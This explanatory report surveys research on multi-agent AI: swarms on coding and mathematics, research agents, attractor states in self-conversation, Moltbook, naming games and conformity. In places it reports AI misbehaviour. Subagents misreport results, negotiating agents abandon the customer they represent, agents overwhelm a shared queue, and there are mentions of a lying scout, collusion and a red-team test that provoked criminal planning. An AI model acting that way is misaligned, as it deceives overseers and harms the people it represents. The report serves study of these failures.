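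Marc Lackenby used it on an open problem about finite groups. A *presentation* describes a group by a set of generators and the relations between them. It is "just finite" if the group is finite but would become infinite if any one of the relations were removed. The problem is whether every finite group has a just finite presentation.

The agents first found some presentations that aren't "just finite". This didn't settle the question, because the same group may have another presentation that is just finite. A reviewer agent then noticed a method that might prove the answer was yes. The coordinator wrote up a proof, and a reviewer found a gap in it. Lackenby read the rejected proof anyway, thought its strategy "really, really clever", and realised he knew how to fill the gap. The system then wrote a complete proof, which he generalised and revised.

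The reviewer agents were useful here because they supplied the method and found a real mistake. They are less reliable when the writing agent can't fix a mistake. Zheng and colleagues report that, in rare cases, repeated revision produces an argument that is still wrong but whose error the reviewers no longer detect. A proof checker would reject such an argument, at least in areas of mathematics that people have already formalised. In other cases the agents never agree and their reasoning gets worse with each round, which users call a "death spiral".

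The system also solved 23 of 48 very difficult problems (48%) in FrontierMath Tier 4, a record at the time. Its underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had scored 19%. The comparison doesn't control for the amount of computation, because the usual test limits a model's tokens and the co-mathematician had no such limit. Zheng and colleagues don't give a price or a typical number of agents, but they compare the computation to that of a long session of AI-assisted programming. Some other mathematicians who tried the system found it less useful than Lackenby did.

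Agents have had more trouble when they had to decide for themselves what counted as a good result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the main research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling the personae of language models, and the other was about detecting changes in the data a model receives. For each question, a lead agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, helped by subagents, had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors. An author of each original paper then graded the result.

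The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Subagents misreported results five times, and the lead agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught every case. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both agents gave up on promising ideas too early. The one studying personae planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods, but settled on one after five hours. The other tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours based on small experiments, and wrote a paper arguing that no such method would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

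Both agents could send drafts to a reviewer agent, which never recommended acceptance and identified many of the faults the authors later criticised. The two agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again with a new approach.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Both graders also co-wrote the study, and some of its lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But the researchers gave the agents an extra day and published the reviews and many of the records. They also repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. That agent spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, and its paper had most of the same problems.

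### Better tests or more agents?

| Project | Agents at once | Main check during the work | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C compiler | 16 | Test suites and GCC | Builds Linux, with gaps |
| Browser | Hundreds or more | Judge agent | Displays pages with visible faults |
| Bun port | About 64 | Existing tests, plus reviewer agents | In everyday use |
| Vulnerability search | 45 | Arbiter agent | 266 reported flaws |
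| Fantasy games | 10 to 80 | Other agents | Poor |
| AI co-mathematician | Not stated | Reviewer agents and a mathematician | Solved an open problem |
| AI research papers | Lead and subagents | Reviewer agents | Rejected |

The number of agents doesn't predict the results well. The largest team built the rough browser, and one of the smallest built the compiler. But these projects also differ in their models, difficulty and amount of human help, so the table alone can't show that the tests explain the difference in results.

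Changes within a single project are better evidence. Carlini's 16 agents were stuck on the Linux kernel until he gave them a better test, and they then made progress without adding agents. Anthropic's games stayed bad even when it used up to eight times as many agents. AI research shows a similar contrast. Kirgis and colleagues cite several projects in which a program scored each attempt and agents beat human experts, for example at training small language models efficiently.

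Even with a good test, the result also depends on the model. Carlini had set earlier Claude models the same compiler project, and Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. In the vulnerability search, a swarm on Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws, compared with 266 for Mythos Preview. Organisation can matter as well, since Cursor's agents made much more progress once they had planners.

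Projects with good tests may also succeed partly because the work is less original. People can usually write thorough tests only when they already know what the answer should look like. GCC could check the new compiler because it already compiles Linux, and Bun's tests were available because Bun already existed. Lackenby's problem is the best counterexample here, because nobody knew the answer, and an expert had to recognise that a rejected proof was worth saving.

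A check is also more useful if it shows the agents what to do next. A compiler error gives the line that needs fixing, and 64 agents could work through 16,000 such errors. A reviewer's objection that the examples in a research paper looked hand-picked was just as correct, but the agent would have had to design a new study to answer it.

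## What happens when AI personae talk with no task to finish?

Two AI personae that talk with no task to finish usually drift into a pattern typical of the model behind them and stay in it. Pairs of Claude Opus 4 ended up exchanging spiritual verse, while pairs of GPT-5.2 designed systems that nobody had requested. Such a pattern is called an *attractor* because conversations settle into it from many different starting points. Most of the experiments below stop at a turn limit because there is no external check or critic to end them.

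### Claude in conversation with itself

Anthropic described the best-known case in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on how it tested the model. Researchers connected two instances of the model and gave them an open-ended prompt such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the instances soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and moved on to spiritual or poetic language. By the thirtieth turn, most pairs were writing about cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or nearly blank messages. Kyle Fish, who ran the experiments, said in the Asterisk interview *Claude Finds God* that he spent "one surreal night" reading the transcripts.

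Anthropic counted words and emoji in 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long. The word "consciousness" appeared in all of them, 96 times on average. The emoji averages are less informative because a few conversations skew them. A spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but 2,725 of its roughly 3,000 uses were in a single one.

Anthropic's 90–100% figure is for the philosophical talk near the beginning. For the cosmic themes at the end, the card gives no figure, only the word "most". People often quote the 90–100% instead as the rate at which Claude reached what Anthropic called the "spiritual bliss" attractor. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, a forum post that proposes three explanations for the attractor, puts that rate at about 100%.

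When the instances could end the conversation themselves, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before the spiritual language, the emoji and the silence. So the strangest material appeared because a program kept requesting replies after the conversation had reached a natural end. CAMEL's personae kept saying goodbye for a similar reason.

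Opus 4 sometimes entered the same state even when it had a task. In automated safety tests that gave it a specific job or role, this happened within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. In one, another model was trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and Opus 4 began by planning a criminal network with darknet nodes and dead drops but ended up writing about a "gateless gate".

Anthropic repeated the experiment with several generations of Claude for the 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, again with 200 conversations of 30 turns per model. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. Half of Claude Haiku 4.5's conversations were mainly about the conversation itself, while half of Mythos Preview's centred on uncertainty, usually about its own experience.

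The way conversations ended also changed between models. Long runs of capital letters, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji appeared in 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onward. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 mostly ended up sending single emoji back and forth. In 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations, the two instances discussed, coherently but in circles, why they couldn't finish. In one, they wrote a sonnet together and said goodbye. One instance promised not to answer again, but when the other thanked it, it replied with a turtle.

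The bliss pattern is therefore specific to some Claude models of 2024 and 2025. Anthropic may have trained later models to avoid it, or it may have disappeared as a side effect of other changes. The table of contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its June models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, has no heading for such conversations.

### Infinite Backrooms and Truth Terminal

People outside Anthropic had been publishing such conversations for more than a year. In March 2024, Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher in New Zealand, connected two instances of Claude 3 Opus, had them explore an imaginary computer through a command line, and let them talk without intervening. He posted the transcripts on a website called Infinite Backrooms. Some conversations produced invented religions, including one based on an obscene picture that circulated on the early internet.

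Ayrey then used material from these conversations to train a version of Meta's Llama model. He called it Truth Terminal and gave it an account on X, where it promoted the invented religion. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin in July 2024. In October, a stranger created a cryptocurrency named after the religion. Truth Terminal endorsed it, and the currency's market value briefly passed $1 billion.

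In the original conversations, the models' output went back only to the models. With Truth Terminal, it also came back as training data and through an audience whose replies became new prompts. Ayrey chose the training material and vetted the posts, so the episode is poor evidence of what a model would do if left alone, though it is better evidence that people will amplify a persona they find entertaining.

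### How small tendencies grow

An open-ended prompt gives the model almost no information about what the conversation is for, so the model has to infer this from the rest of its context window, which after a few turns is mostly earlier replies. Each reply is further evidence of what kind of conversation this is and shapes the next reply, which is why a conversation can go so far in one direction.

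Suppose a model initially assigns a 1% probability to being in a mystical conversation, and a slightly mystical message is twice as likely in such a conversation as in an ordinary one. By Bayes' rule, each such message doubles the odds. They rise from 1:99 to 128:99 after seven messages, a probability of 56%, and the probability reaches 91% after ten. A language model doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but it learned to predict text, and text that has become steadily more mystical for seven messages usually continues that way.

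A person would normally interrupt the drift toward mysticism by changing the subject. A second instance of the same model has the same inclinations and reads the same transcript, so it reinforces the drift. The models' only reason to treat the conversation as mystical is that they have made it so themselves.

A single model can also drift when it receives no new information. Anthropic tested how Mythos Preview responds to a user who writes "hi" again and again. The model remarked on the repetition for about seven turns, then began telling stories and fun facts, which grew more elaborate over the next 50 to 100 turns. In one story, eleven animals from "Hi-topia" went on a quest to confront "Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter". Eventually the replies shrank to an emoji or two. All the new material in the context window came from the model's own replies.

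The small tendency that starts the process probably comes from training. In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that Anthropic presumably trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and that the resulting character is "kind of a hippie". Such a character has a slight bias towards talking about consciousness, which can accumulate in a loop. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement that the attractor emerged without intentional training for it, since training the character could be enough to produce it.

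If that is right, conversations between models with different characters should end differently. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, describes 30-turn conversations between copies of many models, each with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and one of five open-ended opening lines. GPT-5.2 turned to engineering and produced notebooks, rules and decision procedures. Grok 4.1 Fast produced ecstatic nonsense in capital letters. One reader replied that opening lines such as "Go wherever feels right" sound vaguely hippie-ish and might influence the results. The opening lines probably do have some influence, but they can't explain why different models responded to the same lines so differently.

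GPT-5.2's habit also persisted despite attempts to stop it. When the opening line was an instruction to talk about climbing, the conversation began normally but got stuck in a loop. When a system prompt forbade its usual behaviour, it still built a branching decision system by turn 22. With both measures, it stayed on climbing but analysed the causes of failures in the style it usually applies to software. A climber who read some of these discussions thought they sounded like "people who have read a lot about climbing but have never actually done it".

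### Which models pull and which yield

When two different models talk, each has its own tendencies, and one usually changes more than the other. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one agent supporting a statement and the other opposing it. They paired seven models, mostly small ones, with copies of themselves and with each other.

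A separate model turned each message into an *embedding*, a list of 384 numbers, with similar messages getting similar numbers. Ko and Geiping subtracted the average for each topic, which left mostly manner and emphasis. When models debated copies of themselves, the conversations all started in roughly the same region, and then each model's conversations moved to their own region. This also happened when the agents had neutral roles instead of opposing ones.

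To measure influence, let s_A be the point where model A ends when it debates itself, s_B the same for model B, and m the point where A ends when it debates B. The pull of B on A is

α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|².

If α is 0, A hasn't moved towards B's usual ending. If it is 1, A has moved the whole distance.

Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least towards its partners, with an average α of 0.27. It also pulled every partner more strongly than the partner pulled it, although the difference with Qwen 3.5 was tiny. Gemini Flash (0.54) and Nemotron (0.59) moved more than halfway towards their partners. GPT-4.1 nano moved furthest (0.67), and Ko and Geiping call it especially malleable. However, their list pairs it only with GPT-4o mini, another small model from the same company, so it may move less towards a model that is less like it.

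The contrast between models is more reliable than the values themselves. The formula measures both A's movement and the distance to B from s_A, the point where A's debate with itself ended. If that point was unusual, any other ending will tend to look like a move towards B, even if B had no influence. The models also moved sideways by 0.73 to 0.89 on the same scale, which on average was further than they moved towards their partners. Overall, two models ended 24% closer together after debating each other than after debating themselves.

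Another model scored the debates for traits such as agreement and flattery, which gives a better idea of which traits passed from one model to the other. Claude Haiku often comments on the conversation it is having, and its partners did so more than usual. Gemini Flash-Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 made their partners more flattering.

Opinions did not follow the same pattern. After every turn, each agent filled in a questionnaire about its position. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutral answers whichever side they had to argue, and in some debates a GPT model assigned to oppose a statement came to support it. Grok 4.1 held a strongly supportive position throughout. Agents can therefore come to sound alike while they still disagree, so someone who monitors only the tone of a conversation could easily think they agree.

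### When an agent copies its partner

Influence of this kind does more harm when an agent is supposed to represent someone. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had customer agents negotiate with seller agents over hotel rooms, cars and supplies. Each agent had private instructions and tools, and saw only the other's messages. In one case, the customer's agent began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted.

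Shekkizhar and colleagues say an agent is *echoing* when it abandons its persona and mirrors its partner. In more than 2,500 conversations, the rate of echoing ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model and the setting. It typically began after seven or more turns. A model's size did not predict the rate, since two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 echoed in only about 10% of conversations, less often than many larger models.

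More reasoning hardly helped. Reasoning models echoed in 32.8% of conversations and other models in 37.7%, and the rate was almost the same at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Telling the customer's agent that it represented "the customer's interests only" wasn't enough either, though such prompts reduced the rate. Requiring structured replies worked best, bringing the rate down to 9%.

Recording only whether the deal went through would have missed all this, because a booking shows that the two agents reached a deal but not whether the customer's agent was still bargaining for the customer. About 93% of the conversations ended in a completed transaction, and the researchers looked for echoing only among those. They had GPT-4o read the transcripts to find it, and GPT-4o agreed with human reviewers in 91% of the 150 conversations they checked.

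Customer agents lost their personae more often than seller agents. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training data may contain more examples of a model speaking for a business. Put more simply, companies train these models to offer help, which is the hotel's role in the conversation. An agent that loses its customer persona may be returning to the role it was trained for most. This can't be the whole explanation, because CAMEL's assistants drifted the other way in 2023 and started giving orders.

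### A town with 25 residents

The best-known early community of personae was a simulated town called Smallville. Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford University and Google described it in 2023 in *Generative Agents*. Its 25 residents ran on the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Each began with a paragraph about their job, character and relationships. After that, the program determined what each resident would remember.

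The program recorded everything a resident saw, did or heard as a dated sentence in a list. The list soon became too long for the context window, so whenever a resident had to act or speak, the program ranked the memories and supplied only the best ones:

score = recency + importance + relevance.

A memory's recency score fell by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the program last retrieved the memory, so after a day the score was at 89%. The model rated each new memory's importance from 1 to 10, with brushing one's teeth near the bottom and a break-up near the top. Relevance measured how similar the memory's embedding was to the current situation's. The program scaled all three scores from 0 to 1 before adding them.

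Suppose a resident meets a friend who asks about her plans for the week. Yesterday's party invitation might score 0.4 for recency, 0.7 for importance and 0.9 for relevance, a total of 2.0. This morning's breakfast might score 1.0, 0.1 and 0.1, a total of 1.2. The invitation goes into the prompt, and she will probably mention it.

Two or three times a day, the program also prompted the model to draw conclusions from a resident's recent memories, and stored the conclusions as new memories. A resident could therefore act on the model's summary of its own earlier text. Residents drew up daily plans in the same way.

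The researchers gave one resident, the café owner Isabella Rodriguez, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party, and left the rest to the simulation. She invited customers and friends, and some of them told others. One resident helped decorate and invited a man she had a crush on. After two days, 12 other residents knew about the party, and five of them came. Of the other seven, three said they had conflicting plans, and four had expressed interest but never planned to go.

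The researchers interviewed the residents and checked that those who claimed to know about the party had a memory of hearing about it. This confirms that the news spread through conversation and that the model didn't make it up when asked. The party itself was the researchers' idea, though. The residents only invited one another and attended, and the model's training data would have included many accounts of people doing both.

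Smallville's residents were also unusually polite and rarely refused a suggestion. Other residents gave Isabella ideas for her party that had nothing to do with her interests, such as a Shakespeare reading, and she seldom said no. Over time, she began to describe their interests as her own. Park and colleagues attributed the politeness to the model's training to follow instructions. They also measured success by asking people how believable the residents' answers were, so a good imitation of human behaviour would score well.

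### Moltbook

In January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit where only AI agents are supposed to post. Many of the early agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that gives a language model access to its owner's computer and accounts. Owners told their agents to read the site's instructions and sign up. A timer then prompted each agent at regular intervals to visit the site, read other agents' posts and perhaps write something.

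The agents exchanged technical tips, wrote about "my human" and debated whether they were conscious. Some announced a religion called Crustafarianism, and others proposed private spaces or languages that people couldn't read. Many people interpreted screenshots of such posts as signs that agents were organising themselves. According to MIT Technology Review, one of the most widely shared posts, a call for private spaces, came from a person advertising an app.

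Faking a post was easy. The security company Wiz found that the site had no way to verify that a post came from an AI. It also found the site's database open to outsiders and counted about 17,000 owners behind 1.5 million registered agents. Even a post written by a model may have been a person's idea, because a genuine agent will post whatever its owner asks for.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li tried to use posting times to distinguish agents acting on their own from agents directed by people. OpenClaw's timer prompts agents at regular intervals, so regular posts probably come from the timer, while irregular posts suggest that a person intervened. Li examined six phenomena that had spread widely, including the religion. None came from an account that was clearly running by itself. Three came from accounts with irregular posting times, one from an account with a mixed pattern, and two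 from accounts that had posted too little to classify.

The method is clever but can't settle whether an owner directed what an agent wrote. An owner may start an agent at odd hours without telling it what to write. An owner may also write "You are the prophet of a new religion" into the system prompt and leave the agent to run on a timer, and the agent would then look entirely autonomous.

In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, David Holtz studied the first three and a half days of posts on Moltbook. He found that 93.5% of comments received no reply and that about a third of messages were exact copies of a few templates. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Ming Li and colleagues found that agents changed very little in response to the agents they interacted with.

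The structure of the site may explain why this seems to contradict the debates, in which models clearly influenced each other. Most messages on Moltbook got no reply, whereas every message in a 20-turn debate gets one, so tendencies had little chance to grow through feedback. Controlled populations of agents that interact repeatedly do develop shared conventions, as a later section describes.

Consciousness is the one Moltbook theme that can be explained without human interference. The LessWrong post on attractors found that discussions of consciousness were among the most upvoted on the site. The researchers then built a small imitation of the site from its main prompts and some of its data, with no other people involved, and Claude turned to consciousness after turn 20. This shows that Claude can take up the subject without an owner suggesting it, though it can't show who wrote any particular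 post on the real site.

### Imitation, training or preference?

One explanation for the talk of awakening and religion is that the models are imitating fiction. Their training data includes many stories in which machines become conscious, and an opening line about two AIs with complete freedom resembles the start of one. The LessWrong experiments give this some support. When one of the two models had to play a human user, Grok's conversations moved to fantasy football, video games and recipes. Claude, in the same role, mainly invented ways to leave, such as closing the browser tab.

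But models from different companies have presumably read much of the same fiction, and their conversations still settle on different themes. Fiction may supply the themes, while something else determines which ones a model adopts. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one of them without stories about AI, and let each talk to itself. An easier test would be to tell the same model in half of its conversations that its partner is a person.

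The evidence for an effect of training is stronger. The developers of the open Olmo models publish versions from different stages of training, and *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes how several of these versions behaved. An early version that had learned from example conversations kept repeating safety rules. A later version discussed actual topics, but all five of its conversations got stuck repeating the same paragraphs back and forth. After training on comparisons between better and worse answers, the conversations became varied and included programming tutorials and fantasy stories with a plot. Early in reinforcement learning, they covered physics and vampire squid. After 2,300 steps, four out of five had turned to stillness and silence.

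Since the opening lines stayed the same, training must account for much of the difference, although five conversations per version is a small sample. The results count against the post's theory that long conversations push a model back to how it behaved before it became an assistant. That theory would explain the repetition in early versions, but the talk of stillness appeared in late versions, which had the most training as an assistant. The changes between generations of Claude also suggest that training has an effect.

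There is weak evidence that the models prefer these states. When Anthropic showed Opus 4 the transcripts of its conversations with itself and asked for an interpretation, it described them as joyous, if it had any experience at all, and recommended that such conversations continue. But a model with a warm and enthusiastic character might praise any transcript with the same tone. Researchers could check by showing it equally cheerful conversations that ended differently.

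Opus 4's behaviour when it could leave the conversation is more informative. A model seeking spiritual bliss would have had every reason to stay, but Opus 4 typically left before reaching that state. One commenter on LessWrong compared the attractors to someone finishing a bowl of crisps when already full. Each step follows easily from the last, even though the person wouldn't have chosen the result.

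Training and preference aren't mutually exclusive explanations, since a model could acquire a preference through training. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the differences between its models amount to personalities "in some meaningful sense" or are only trained habits of style. Its tests of task preferences could be adapted to help find out. Researchers had Opus 4 choose between pairs of tasks, with the option of doing nothing, and ranked the tasks by its choices. It rated 87% of harmful tasks below doing nothing, compared with 8% of beneficial ones. A similar test could include a long conversation with another instance as an option. Preference would become a plausible explanation if a model chose that conversation in advance, gave up a task it normally rates highly to have it, and returned to the same theme after an interruption. Habit would be enough to explain a model that drifted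 to the theme only when reading its own words.

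## Why is a group hard to predict from its members?

A group of agents is hard to predict from its members because researchers usually test an agent alone, with little in its context window except the task. In a group, the window also contains what other agents have done, and an agent may respond to that in ways the test didn't cover. Its response then becomes part of what the others see. Through this feedback loop, two personae in conversation can drift a long way, and dozens or thousands of agents can reach a result that no test of one agent would suggest.

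### A convention out of nothing

The simplest demonstrations use a *naming game*, in which agents try to agree on an arbitrary name. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had populations of 24 agents play it. Each population ran on a single model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three Llama models, all from 2023 and 2024.

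In each interaction, a program picks two agents at random. Each chooses a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points; otherwise, both lose 50. Each agent's prompt includes its last five interactions and an instruction to maximise its own points. The prompt doesn't mention a population, so an agent has a reason to match its current partner but no reason to want everyone to use the same letter.

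At first, most pairs failed to match and several letters were about equally popular. Then one letter quickly took over. With every model except the oldest, Llama 2, the whole population had settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. Populations of 200 agents also agreed on one, as did populations that chose from all 26 letters.

Some letters won much more often than others. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, populations always settled on A because individual agents overwhelmingly chose A from the start. When the list was cut to ten letters that didn't include A, individual agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 2 showed no significant preference in their first choice, but their populations still favoured particular letters.

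Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in a version with only two letters, Q and M. In 10,000 trials, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, and in its second interaction it did so 48.7% of the time. Both figures are compatible with chance. In the third interaction, the figure rose to 56.3%.

The bias came from how the agent responded to its own history. After failing twice, first by playing M against a partner's Q and then Q against a partner's M, the Llama agent picked M 84.8% of the time. If the letters in that history are swapped, an unbiased agent should pick Q 84.8% of the time, but the Llama agent picked it only 45.1% of the time.

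Interaction then strengthens the bias. If two agents each choose M 56.3% of the time, they both choose M in about 32% of meetings and both choose Q in about 19%. More agents therefore remember succeeding with M than with Q, and an agent almost always repeats a letter that has just succeeded.

So the agents had a bias that testing their first choice could not have revealed. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) instead measured how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible history. With a memory of five interactions, there are (4⁶ − 1)/3 = 1,365 histories. After checking that the method matched live groups, they used the stored probabilities to simulate populations much too large to run on real models.

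So a group can be predicted from a member if someone tests the member in every situation the group could put it in, but that is rarely possible. With ten words instead of two, there would be more than ten billion histories, and when agents exchange ordinary text, there is no complete list of histories to test.

### How the size of a group changes the result

Flint and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, on pairs of words with social meanings. Sometimes the group reversed the individual preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". All four models had nearly the same individual preference between "her" and "his", but groups built from two of the models settled on "her", while groups built from the other two settled on "his".

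GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between the words "White" and "African". Groups of three settled on "African" 60% of the time, groups of ten 72%, groups of a hundred 98%, and groups of a thousand almost always. A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large group the luck averages out and a small bias in how agents respond to their histories decides it.

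The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A trial with ten agents can therefore be a poor guide to a deployment with a thousand. City St George's, the London university behind the naming-game studies, has pointed out that safety tests usually cover one agent or, at most, groups of one fixed size.

Flint and colleagues call these results "collective misalignment", meaning that the group's preference differs from the individual's. They don't claim that either preferred word is correct.

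### How many agents it takes to change a convention

Once a population had agreed on a letter, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter. Similar experiments with people suggest that such a committed minority can change a convention when it makes up about 25% of the group.

For language models the figure ranged from 2% to 67%. The 2% was for Llama 3, where it meant one agent in a population of 48. The agents in that population remembered only three interactions instead of five, which may have made their convention easier to overturn. The 67% was for Llama 2, where the committed agents were a majority. Some letters were also much harder to displace than others. Llama 3.1 populations that started out agreeing on the weaker letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

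### Agreement without a reward

Agents in the naming game earn points for matching. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) removed both the points and the memory in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*. *Science Advances* published the study in August 2026, but its ten models date from 2024 or earlier.

Half the agents start with the letter k and half with z. The program picks one agent at random, shows it a list of its "friends" with their current letters, and asks which letter it wants to support. The prompt includes no instruction to agree with anyone. The program repeats this process until all the agents have the same letter or time runs out.

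Let m be the lead of k over z as a share of the group, so that m is 0 if the group is evenly split and 1 if everyone has k. The probability that an agent picks k is roughly

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the *majority force*, measures how strongly the model follows the majority. The same formula describes how atoms in a magnet align with each other. It fitted every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo.

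Suppose 60 of 100 agents have k, so m is 0.2. If β is 0.8, the next agent picks k with 58% probability. That is slightly below k's current share, so the lead tends to shrink. If β is 3, the probability is 77% and the lead tends to grow. The boundary between shrinking and growing is at β = 1.

Complete agreement requires a stronger majority force. Even when everyone else has k, an agent still picks z with a probability of about e^(−2β). In a group of N agents, the expected number of dissenters is therefore about N · e^(−2β), which falls below one when

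β > ½ ln N.

A group of 50 needs a β of about 2 to reach agreement, and a group of 1,000 needs about 3.5. But for most models β fell as the group grew, so above a certain size it was too low. This limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size tested. Beyond the limit, the time needed to agree grows exponentially with group size, so in practice the group stays divided.

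The evidence is thinnest for the largest groups. In the 2025 version of the paper, the time 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents needed to reach agreement came from a single run. The comparison with people is also weak. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* compares the limit with Dunbar's number, the 150 to 200 relationships a person can supposedly maintain, but the agents only had to read a list. De Marzo himself says in ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* that the study doesn't show "that agents can already work together on complex tasks".

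### When the majority is wrong

What if the agents aren't neutral between the options? De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, such as renewable energy against fossil fuels. They added a bias h to the formula:

P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. When the group is evenly split, an agent picks its preferred opinion 69% of the time. When 95% of the group holds the other opinion, the agent picks its preferred one only 6% of the time. A group that starts there will stay close to that split for a very long time, even though every member prefers the minority opinion. For β = 2, a group can get stuck like this whenever h is below about 0.27.

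By this measure, groups of agents running Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, and groups running GPT-5 mini on about 30%. In one experiment, the researchers added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to 50 ordinary ones, which changed sides and did not change back after the 35 were removed. By contrast, even 225 such agents changed the group's opinion on renewable energy only while they were present.

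The paper calls the stuck groups misaligned, but this only means that they held the opposite of their usual opinion. One choice was between cats and dogs. The agents named an opinion and never had to act on it. They had little or no opportunity to reason before answering, and no memory of having held a different view.

Majorities can also mislead agents when there is a correct answer. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes a related study in which models compared the lengths of lines. The models were always right when they answered alone. When a prompt said that other participants had chosen the wrong line, the models began to choose it too, especially if the prompt described those participants as scientists or judges instead of children or chatbots. This may partly explain why debate doesn't reliably beat a plain vote.

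### Miscoordination: everyone has the same idea

Whether agreement is good depends on what the agents are supposed to be doing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures into three types. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In *conflict*, agents with different goals fail to cooperate when they could all have gained from it. In *collusion*, agents cooperate when people want them to compete.

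Anthropic's experiments from August 2026, which also included the test with the lying scout, have examples of all three.

The miscoordination happened in an early version of the experiment in which swarms built a fantasy game. Thirty agents running on the same model started at the same time, and each could create a *branch*, a separate line of changes in the code repository. Eighteen of them named their branch "mvp-game-loop". The name is fine for a single agent, so testing one agent alone would not have revealed the problem.

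Anthropic saw the same thing in other tasks. Agents in a writing workshop could choose any subject, and in several runs more than one of them called its first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When each agent in a swarm had to make something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light to draw realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have told each other what they were building.

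Agents with the same model, prompt and surrounding program differ only in the random choice of tokens, which has little effect when one option is much more likely than the rest. Adding an agent's number to its branch name would prevent that clash. It's harder to prevent 30 agents from making the same bad decision, because nobody knows in advance which decision it will be.

### Conflict over a job queue

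In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. They had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times per second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests.

This is a conflict by Hammond and colleagues' definition if each agent cares only about its own jobs, though it may look like miscoordination. Frequent requests help an agent as long as the others ask less often. When every agent makes them, none gains an advantage and the requests overwhelm the system. Again, testing one agent would probably not reveal the problem, since a single program asking 30 times per second might get its jobs through quickly.

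Hammond and colleagues cite a similar result from 2024. In a test called GovSim, groups of language models shared resources such as the fish in a lake. Even with the most advanced models of the time, the resource survived in only 54% of runs.

Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on rules, though it notes that whether this works depends on their instructions and on how willing the model is to cooperate. For a queue, the operator could limit how often each agent may make a request, which works even if the agents don't cooperate, but someone has to foresee the problem.

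### Conflict over incompatible orders

In Anthropic's most serious example, three copies of the same model each received an ordinary request to translate the same Python program, but into different languages, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. The program ran on a machine that all three could change, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. It ran the experiment 120 times per model, and each run lasted four hours.

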